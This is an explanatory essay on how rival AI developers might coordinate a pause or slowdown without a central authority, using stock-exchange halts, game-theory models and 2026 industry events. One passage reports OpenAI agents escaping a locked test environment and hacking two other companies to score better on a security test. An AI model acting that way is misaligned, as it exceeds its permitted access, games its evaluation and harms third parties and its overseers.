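# Pausing AI development among rival developers without a central authority

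## What a pause needs and what a central authority would supply

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to specified work on AI models. It usually covers training models more capable than today's, but it could also cover other work, such as using AI systems to do AI research. Pacing is a milder measure that limits how fast models gain capability without stopping the work. Both mainly concern frontier developers, the companies or state programmes whose models are among the most capable of the day. The best known are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind, and Chinese developers are close enough behind to matter.

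People who want a pause, or at least the option of one, mostly worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human input. If this happens faster than researchers can check the results, humans could lose control of the systems. A pause would give safety research and public institutions time to catch up. The usual objections are that it would delay new medicines and other benefits, and that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued.

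A central authority that could order all the developers concerned to stop, and punish those that did not, would mostly remove the worry about careless rivals. No such authority exists, so a pause has to rest on agreement, and any developer who agrees can still defect by continuing the forbidden work, openly or in secret. The agreement is stable only if no developer can gain by defecting while the others comply. Game theorists call this situation an equilibrium.

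### Trading halts and the flash crash

Stock exchanges show what an authority contributes to a pause, because they stop and restart a fiercely competitive activity fairly often. Suppose a share price collapses within minutes. A trader who could keep dealing while everyone else stopped might make a fortune, so nobody would volunteer to stop first. Nobody has to volunteer, because the exchange's computers stop matching orders for everybody at the same instant if the price move meets a condition the exchange has set in advance. (A condition set in advance to trigger a pause is called a tripwire.) Every trade on the exchange runs through those computers, so the exchange can see them all. It also settles disputes over trades made in the last few seconds, can fine or expel members who break its rules, and announces when trading reopens.

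A trading halt on an exchange depends little on punishment, because nobody can trade there once the computers stop matching orders. AI developers own or rent their own data centres and have no shared system that could be shut down in the same way.

On 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", American markets had two halts, only one of which covered everyone. Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reported on the crash twelve days later in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Prices had already slipped on news of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2:30 pm, they fell more than 5% further in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly.

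The halt that covered everyone was in the futures market. The E-mini S&P 500, a contract on the future value of an index of large American companies, trades on a single exchange. The exchange's software pauses trading when a cascade of stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level) would move the price outside a preset range, here 6 points either way. At 2:45:28 it stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Afterwards selling pressure eased somewhat, buyers returned and prices steadied, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the regulators' final report. The pause may not explain all of that, but it applied to every trader, so none could deal in the contract while others waited. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, later urged regulators to require similar brief pauses, and uniform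 price limits, across the stock markets.

Unlike the futures, an American share trades on many exchanges and other venues at once. The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism that slowed trading after a sharp price move so that more buyers and sellers could arrive. Only New York used it, and trading continued as normal elsewhere. CME Group reported that Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures had turned upwards, and that New York had put all three into its slow mode. About 14% of securities fell by clearly more than the market as a whole, some of them to one penny.

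Some people told the regulators that New York's lone slowdown made things worse, because orders went to other venues for immediate execution and left New York with fewer buyers. Others believed that it gave buy orders time to build up and absorb the selling. The staff of the CFTC and SEC treated the harm as a hypothesis. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, was firmer and blamed "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" for aggravating the disruption, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. The episode shows how a halt by one party could backfire, with business moving to whoever is still open, though it does not prove that this happens. Customers, investors and engineers could leave a paused AI developer in much the same way.

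The comparison is imperfect in two respects. First, the exchanges took back some traders' gains by cancelling trades at prices 60% or more below those of 2:40. A developer that trains a better model during a pause might have to delete it, but its engineers would still know how they made it. Second, the exchanges had an authority above them, the SEC. It had no common rule in place for halting individual shares, but within two weeks its staff expected the exchanges to propose one. Rival AI developers who found a similar gap in their agreement would have no such authority to turn to.

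### The jobs that rivals would have to share out

Without an authority, somebody among the developers, or somebody they all accept, has to do the following:

- Say exactly what stops. It could be training runs above a certain amount of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that go into training and running models), or research by AI systems, or the release of finished models. Each choice leaves something else running.
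- Choose the tripwire and decide when events have met it. An exchange watches a price that everybody can see. AI capability has no such price.
- Get everyone to stop at about the same time. Since nobody wants to go first, the natural instrument is a conditional commitment, a promise to pause that binds only if named others, or enough others, pause too. It needs a participation threshold: the number or set of developers that must join before the promise takes effect.
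- Find out whether the others really have stopped, which is what verification means. Here the detection lag matters, the time between a change in a rival's work and the moment others learn of it. For an exchange it is practically zero.
- Settle arguments. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and a developer doing it during a pause will say that it is keeping the agreement.
- Make a breach cost something, and soon enough. The response window is the time left to answer a secret advance before it becomes decisive. If the detection lag is longer than that, a threatened penalty comes too late to matter.
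- Do something about developers who never agreed to anything.
- End the pause, preferably for everyone at once, since whoever resumes first gets a head start.

### How the question became practical

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No company did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause made little sense then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little use for the extra months. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that even one or two more years of such study could greatly reduce the danger.

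In January 2026, days after appearing at Davos, Amodei published a 38-page essay warning of the "real danger" of superhuman AI (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). On 4 June, two senior people at Anthropic, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, wrote in a blog post that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Chan and O'Brien, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, 2026). By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase (The Irish Times, 2026). Anthropic made a pause depend on several well-funded labs in several countries stopping on the same terms, and it wanted a way to verify that they had (Fortune, 2026). A day before the blog post, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting by themselves, must settle the rules.

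On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a security test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This was a real pause, but it bound no other developer.

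The same accident bears on two of the jobs above. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face caught the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If a developer can be days late in learning what its own models are doing, its rivals are unlikely to learn sooner. OpenAI has also pledged to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the episode may have crossed that threshold. By late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, and nobody else was in a position to rule on it.

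A week after the disclosure, employees of the competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories, who numbered 1,171 in an early version and 1,386 in a later one, included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing such tools before the government gets involved.

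On Saturday 12 September Amodei published his essay, and within nine hours the heads of the other leading American labs had endorsed it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence: Amodei at ten in the morning, Elon Musk of SpaceX an hour later ("Dario is right"), Altman at 12:30 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at seven in the evening. What they endorsed was pacing. Amodei says expressly that he does not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

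1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally awkward and needs government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

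The last step is the hardest, and the second depends on it. Amodei wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because beyond that point the projects that hadn't slowed down would pull ahead. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he ranks the possible global deals by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, looks most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. His idea for the speed limit draws on the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent.

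In September the four men agreed on a direction, and Hassabis said explicitly that the details needed working out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

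Anthropic later acted on a small part of Sacks's dare by pushing back its release schedule and delaying the start of training on its next model by six weeks. Amodei (2026) confirmed this on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also proposed legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards before each new threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, wrote that the eleven weeks since September had brought no new laws and no real enforcement.

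By 8 December, OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models improve, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). They still disagreed about how to measure that improvement and when to slow down.

### Governments that can bind some developers

Even without a central authority, governments can restrict AI developers. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, as Nolan describes. Those orders concerned access to finished models. An order to stop training would go further, and Amodei wants Congress to let the government block dangerous training runs as well as releases. With such a law, the federal government could do for American labs most of what an exchange does for its traders.

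Neither the American nor the Chinese government has power over the other country's AI developers. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help them find out about problems but would not give them that power. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump said at the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, hours before the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards. Burnham now wants a deal among the G20 countries in 2027, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. The G20 has no police or courts, so even if its members reached a deal, each government would have to enforce it at home and watch whether the others did.

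## Why a developer would break a pause

A developer that keeps working while its rivals pause can expect better products, more customers and perhaps a lead that nobody can close. It also prolongs the danger that led everyone to pause, and a disaster would harm it along with the rest. Whether breaking the pause is in its interest depends on how the benefits compare with the danger, and on what it expects its rivals to do.

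### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who think a pause is hopeless usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither defected. People who think a pause could work tend to describe a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In this game, each player does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect.

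Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, show in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that one model can produce either game. In their model, two countries each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The winner gets a payoff A and the other a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

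For a pause, the baseline pace represents keeping the agreement and the accelerated pace represents breaking it. The table below assumes, purely for illustration, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. Each cell gives the developer's own payoff first and its rival's second.

With a shared cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival keeps the pause | Rival breaks the pause |
|---|---|---|
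| **Developer keeps the pause** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Developer breaks the pause** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

With a shared cost of 4, it is a stag hunt:

| | Rival keeps the pause | Rival breaks the pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps the pause** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer breaks the pause** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

When the cost c is 1, a developer gets 7 instead of 6 by cheating a faithful rival and 5 instead of 3 by cheating an unfaithful one, so it cheats in either case. When c is 4, it gets 4 instead of 6 by cheating a faithful rival. Cheating a faithful rival leaves the developer better off only when c is below (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 here. This threshold is the developer's expected gain in prizes from being the only one to accelerate.

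Even in the stag hunt, a developer that expects its rival to cheat should also cheat, because it would get 2 by cheating and 0 by keeping the pause. With these payoffs, it should keep the pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to keep it too. Sustaining a pause in a stag hunt therefore takes much less punishment than in a prisoner's dilemma, but developers need a lot of reassurance that their rivals will comply. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had already argued that the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a "trust dilemma" of this kind. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding shared risks to a game between the United States and China could create conditions for cooperation.

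A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, restates the condition as a probability. Suppose winning the race safely has value W, losing control of the AI does harm D, and nothing changes if nobody builds it. A developer whose rival has stopped then gains by building only if the chance of losing control is below W/(W + D). A mutual pause is therefore an equilibrium once that chance reaches 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

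*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula, the threshold is that high only if winning is at least as good as disaster is bad. One reader of the post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to defeat ageing might value a quick win enormously, which could explain such a high threshold even if disaster means extinction. The two camps may therefore disagree more about how good winning would be than about game theory.

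Both tables also leave out the money that a developer earns on the way to AGI. Abraham and colleagues add it by letting the game run for many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. If breaking the pause brings in an extra 0.1 per round, the incentive to break it grows stronger in the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt remains a stag hunt if AGI has at least about a 5% chance of arriving in any given round. Below that, the steady commercial gain outweighs a catastrophe that seems remote.

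### An argument that shared risk deters nobody

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, two states are already racing, and each compares deploying AGI first with letting its rival deploy first. If the AGI escapes control, both states suffer the same loss, whoever deployed it. The loss therefore cancels out of the comparison, so the size of the disaster has no effect on when the states deploy. A state may even deploy when its expected payoff from doing so is negative. Tan calls this range of cases the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

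The algebra is right, but the loss cancels because the rival deploys anyway, so waiting does nothing to prevent it. In the RAND model, both countries can hold back, and then nobody suffers the loss. Tan acknowledges the difference, and says that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, while the new model describes a race under way. Tan's result therefore explains why two developers who each expect the other to continue find it so hard to stop, however frightened they are, but it does not prove that a pause must break down.

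### Leaders and laggards

The games described so far treat the rivals as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one state start ahead. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and that pausing removes this risk. They then ask how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe win, for each state to prefer pausing.

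For two equal states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, with little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas give a threshold of about 1.6 if the rival pauses and 8.9 if it races. Between those thresholds the states are in a stag hunt, where each does best by matching the other's choice to pause or race. More technological uncertainty, or a prize that leaves the loser 30% of its value, lowers the first threshold to about 0.8.

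If one state has a lead that would win it an even race 88% of the time, it pauses even against a racing rival once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard has little to lose by gambling, so it keeps racing until a catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad. Between those two ratios, the leader stops and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A pause therefore has to satisfy the developer in second place, which may need to fear catastrophe much more than the leader does before it prefers to stop.

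### Pacing when profit and danger build up

A one-time choice between pausing and racing leaves out most of what happens in a real race, where developers watch one another and adjust. The economists Fudenberg and Koh built a richer model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), within two weeks of Amodei's September essay on pacing. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe speed without a government forcing them to.

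At every moment, each firm picks a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, there is a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens if one has not happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

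Until then, firm 1 earns exp(αA₁ − βA₂) per unit of time, where A₁ is its own capability and A₂ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate β. Both firms discount future profits at rate r. In this model, pacing means both firms move along the threshold at speed g, which is free of risk but slower than they could go.

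The outcome depends on where the hazard lies relative to two cutoffs. (If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

| Hazard | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; permanent pacing is not an equilibrium |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; permanent racing is not an equilibrium |

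Each cutoff is the net profit growth a firm gives up by slowing from racing to pacing. If both firms slow, each gives up (1 − g)α from its own progress but avoids losing (1 − g)β to its rival's. The net sacrifice is (1 − g)(α − β), and both firms prefer to race if the hazard is smaller than that. A firm that slows alone gives up the full (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits, so slowing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds that amount.

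In the middle region, both firms would be better off if they both paced, yet racing remains an equilibrium. The danger depends on how far the leading firm has advanced. If the two are level and one slows down, the other still pushes the frontier upwards, so the slower firm bears the same risk and loses ground. A firm with a small lead can gain some safety by holding the frontier at the threshold, but only until its rival catches up. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that tries this against a rival set on racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety.

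To reach joint pacing, the leader has to wait for the follower to catch up. It will do this only if the frontier is not too far above the threshold. If safety has fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting sacrifices too much growth and existing capabilities stay dangerous in the meantime. This is a reason to agree early, though nobody knows where today's models stand relative to any such threshold.

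Faster safety progress favours pacing. Patience also favours it when the hazard grows during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous years at the end. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

This assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed detection lag, L, between developing a capability and releasing it. Only released capabilities earn profit, create danger or become publicly known.

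A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains (1 − g)L units of capability on its rival, where L is the lag before the rival notices. The rival then races too, but it cannot close the gap because both firms have the same top speed. A longer lag makes this permanent lead bigger and the breach more tempting. In the middle region, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is at most L*. Below the lower cutoff, pacing is not an equilibrium however short the lag, and above the upper cutoff it can be one however long the lag.

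An illustrative example shows how this works. Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and let the hazard be 0.8 at any distance above the threshold. The cutoffs are 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so this is the middle region. Per unit of initial profit:

- Pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400.
- Racing together forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.8) = 1/2.8 = 0.357.
- Racing in secret until the rival finds out, and openly after that, is worth (1 − e^(−2.3L))/2.3 + e^(−2.3L)/2.8.

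With no lag, a secret race is worth 0.357, the same as an open one, so a breach loses money. The secret race's value rises toward 1/2.3, or 0.435, as the lag grows, and passes 0.400 at L*, a lag of about 0.35. A firm that breaks the agreement at that lag gets ahead by about 0.17 units of capability, which keeps its profit 19% higher than in a level race for as long as the race lasts.

The unit of time is arbitrary, so 0.35 does not translate into months. What the example can show is how L* responds to the danger. Keeping everything else the same:

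| Hazard | Value of racing together | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | No limit |

If the danger is moderate, a pause therefore holds only if violations are detected very quickly, while a severe danger allows much slower detection. A firm can also gain by giving up some of its own secrecy, for instance by admitting embedded evaluators, because its rival then has less to fear and less reason to race.

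Two of the model's assumptions probably matter for real developers. It treats unreleased AI systems as harmless, but OpenAI's escaped agents were not harmless. A developer racing in secret would run such risks straight away, which should make cheating less attractive. But the model also gives both firms a fixed top speed. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a secret lead could grow faster and faster, and the longest safe lag would be shorter than the formula gives.

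### When stopping is final

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which predates the paper on pacing, starts from this exchange.

Here each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never start again. Only further development is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning from the technology they have. It is as if a disaster would happen at some unknown level of technology, and the firms could avoid it by stopping before they reached that level.

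If each firm sees at once when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will develop the technology. A firm whose rival's technology was frozen would stop at this limit, because the extra profit from continuing would no longer make up for the hazard. When two active firms reach it, either can stop knowing that the other will see this and stop immediately, so neither has a reason to go further. The argument extends to any number of firms, since each one that stops can count on the rest to follow.

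Competition still makes firms go further than they otherwise would. In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a prize that grows by 30% per unit of technology, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by 40% per unit, both compounded continuously. The firms stop at a technology level of about 1.0 if their shares are fixed, but somewhere between about 1.9 and 3.5 if shares depend on who is ahead (with the sensitivity parameter set to 1). The hazard is 0.3 at a level of 1.0 and 0.8 at 3.5.

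A developer has much less reason to pause if its rival will be slow to learn of it. When the news arrives only after a random delay, the firm that stopped loses ground in the meantime and remains exposed to the danger its rival is creating. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a constant hazard of 1, so that a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. For each unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever about 1.2, and stopping alone without the rival ever noticing about 0.7. This is a stag hunt with a very large reward for stopping together. Even so, if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, neither firm gains by stopping first against a rival that races until it hears the news. There is then an equilibrium in which nobody stops and disaster is certain.

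This is the worst case, since the firms could still stop together. A delay of fifteen times the expected life of the race is also very long. Taken at face value, the example is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that when the danger is this great, rational firms that trust each other to be rational can stop together even with poor information.

With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would like to stop second, because the firm that holds out gains a little ground before it learns that its rival has stopped. The result is a war of attrition, in which each firm goes past the ceiling while waiting for the other to stop. This cannot last long if news travels fast, because the extra ground is then worth little and the shared danger continues. Under some further conditions, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay in the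 news.

### Trust, and too little transparency

The firms in that example have no doubt that their rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might face a fanatic, who will never stop whatever happens. How much a firm trusts its rival now means how likely it thinks the rival is to be rational. There are three zones:

- With low trust, nobody stops in any equilibrium. A firm that stopped would too probably be stopping alone.
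- With medium trust, rational firms can stop together on a date they both expect, but neither will go first. Racing forever is an equilibrium as well.
- With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival is otherwise likely to hold out. Two rational firms might still race forever, but the chance of that has an upper limit, which falls rapidly as trust increases.

With the numbers above and an average delay of two time units, medium trust begins at a probability of about 9% and high trust at about 17%. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth much more than racing. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, a firm would need to be about 38% confident in its rival before it could gain by stopping first.

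Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can do harm at some levels of trust, because it makes waiting for confirmation less dangerous. Suppose two firms have agreed on a date to stop, and one thinks the other is only 8% likely to be rational. If the average delay in the news is above 2.3 units of time, the firm does best to stop as planned, since continuing until it had confirmation would be too dangerous. If the delay is below 2.3, the firm prefers to continue until it sees that its rival has stopped. Its rival reasons the same way, so neither stops. The news travels fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.6.

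In this example the problem arises only when trust is between about 7% and 12%, but the mechanism seems more general. Developers who plan to stop on a fixed date should worry about checks that are just good enough to tempt everybody to wait for the results.

The assumption that nobody can restart is a bigger limitation, because a pause allows work to resume. Fudenberg and Koh say that the ceiling disappears if firms can restart. The threat of resuming could then hold firms to an earlier stop, or it could keep a race going beyond the old ceiling. They also note that if existing technology remains dangerous after everyone has stopped, greater danger can prolong the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less reason to be careful.

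### Disagreement about the size of the risk

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms know the hazard and agree on it. Real developers don't know the hazard and disagree about it, and the disagreement alone can break a pause.

One developer might put the shared cost in the two payoff tables at 4 while its rival puts it at 1. The sceptical rival believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will continue whatever the other developer does. The worried developer would pause with a rival it could trust to pause, but it knows it doesn't have one, so it continues too. Even a false suspicion that the other side is sceptical can have the same effect if it pushes the expected chance of cooperation below 50%.

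The less worried a firm is about the hazard, the faster breaches must be detected for it to keep to the agreement. In the worked example, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.8 will keep to the agreement with any detection lag up to 0.35, but a firm that puts it at 0.6 needs a lag below 0.09. The checks therefore have to be fast enough for the less worried firm, and if that firm puts the hazard below 0.5, it will break the agreement however fast the checks are.

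The leaders' public statements are compatible with such differences. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more, Altman has called it "not zero", and Hassabis has called it probably non-negligible. The paper concludes that a pause is feasible given the leaders' own views. But if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and the statements by Altman and Hassabis could describe estimates above or below it.

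Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly perceive the risk, and cite opinion polls, the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the safety institutes that followed. These show growing concern, but not whether any government fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win. Most of the evidence also predates Trump's promise in September 2026 to resist attempts to rein in AI.

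A developer can also race because it believes the danger is great. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI would be 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%. By its estimate, winning reduces the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. If disaster counts as a loss of 100, that adds 10 to the value of winning, and the premium rises with the size of the loss. Tan sees this reasoning in the stated motives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. This motive disappears if the rival has really stopped, but a suspicion that the rival is cheating would bring it back, most strongly in the developer that fears disaster most.

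### More rivals and an unknown hazard

Nearly all these models have two players, but there are more than two developers at the frontier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more into speed and less into safety, and the risk of doom if AGI arrives goes up. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

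Developers also have less reason to trust a pause when more rivals must keep it. Suppose that a single defector ruins the pause, and that each rival is independently 90% likely to keep it. The chance that the pause holds is 90% with one rival but 48% with seven, which is too low to make pausing the better choice in the stag hunt in the second table. Fudenberg and Koh's result that any number of firms can stop together depends on each firm seeing immediately when the others stop and trusting them to be rational.

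Firms and countries are also made up of people with different interests. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year cycle of American presidential elections, which can reward decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit, so a company whose leaders also care about the people who would be harmed should find pacing easier to accept than their model implies.

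The hazard is the hardest thing to estimate, since no one has measured it. One purpose of a pause is to learn more about it, but what developers learn could undermine the agreement. If safety research went well, each developer might lower its estimate of the danger, and a pause that began as a stag hunt could become a prisoner's dilemma before the developers had agreed that it was safe to resume.

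## What sets off the pause

Developers who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree in advance on an event that would make them all pause. Because no central authority would decide whether that event had occurred, they need to choose one that leaves little room for dispute.

Every developer must be able to see the event that triggers the pause, since each will stop only if it expects the rest to stop. It must also be hard to dispute whether the event has happened. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 80% likely to stop if the rival agrees that the trigger has been met, but the trigger is vague, so the rival is only 60% likely to agree. The chance that the rival stops is then 48%, slightly too low to make stopping worthwhile in the stag hunt described earlier. Finally, the event must be hard to hide or fake, because a leading developer has a motive to hide something that would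 halt its work, and a laggard has a motive to announce something that never happened.

### Coordinated pausing

The best-known design comes from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that a dangerous discovery at one developer should stop related work at all of them. It would work like this:

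1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design biological weapons. A model "fails" if it turns out to have them.
2. The developer of a failed model stops training it and does not release it. It also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and publishes no related research.
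3. It notifies the other developers, either directly, by a public announcement or through a third party.
4. The others stop work on similar models too.
5. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and builds safeguards.
6. Everyone resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that started the pause.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett do not specify the danger threshold. They want it to be high, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models get through. They also do not settle when two models are "similar", which could depend on their design, size, training data or compute, so a rival that wants to continue could claim that its own model is different.

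Step 3 also has a drawback, because a warning that a model can do something dangerous reveals to rivals that the capability is within reach. This is one reason the scheme stops related publications.

### Four ways to run the scheme

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to make decisions.

| Version | What it requires | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume |
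|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Published test results, and enough public pressure to make developers act on them | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to accept outside testing, warn the others and pause | The other developers, with contractual penalties and an arbitrator | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | One auditor that can test every member's models and warn the rest | The auditor | The auditor |
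| Legal duty | A law, and a regulator that can investigate and fine | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest option to start but the least favored. A developer that tests its own models can, deliberately or not, run the tests in a way that keeps the models below the threshold for pausing. A contract is more binding, but competitors who sign one may face antitrust problems. A developer could also break the contract and pay the penalty if the lead it gained were worth more.

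They think the shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable. It suits a tripwire particularly well because every member faces the same tests and gets the result from the same source. If each developer hired its own auditor, the developers would have to agree on a danger threshold across different tests, and one that was behind might want to set off a pause to catch up. But developers would have to place a great deal of trust in a single auditor, since its judgement could cost one of them billions of dollars.

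In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought only one organisation, the nonprofit ARC Evals (now METR), could serve as an auditor whose verdict would stop a developer. METR investigated both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but as an outside examiner without that power.

### What could serve as a trigger

A failed test is only one of the events that developers could agree on.

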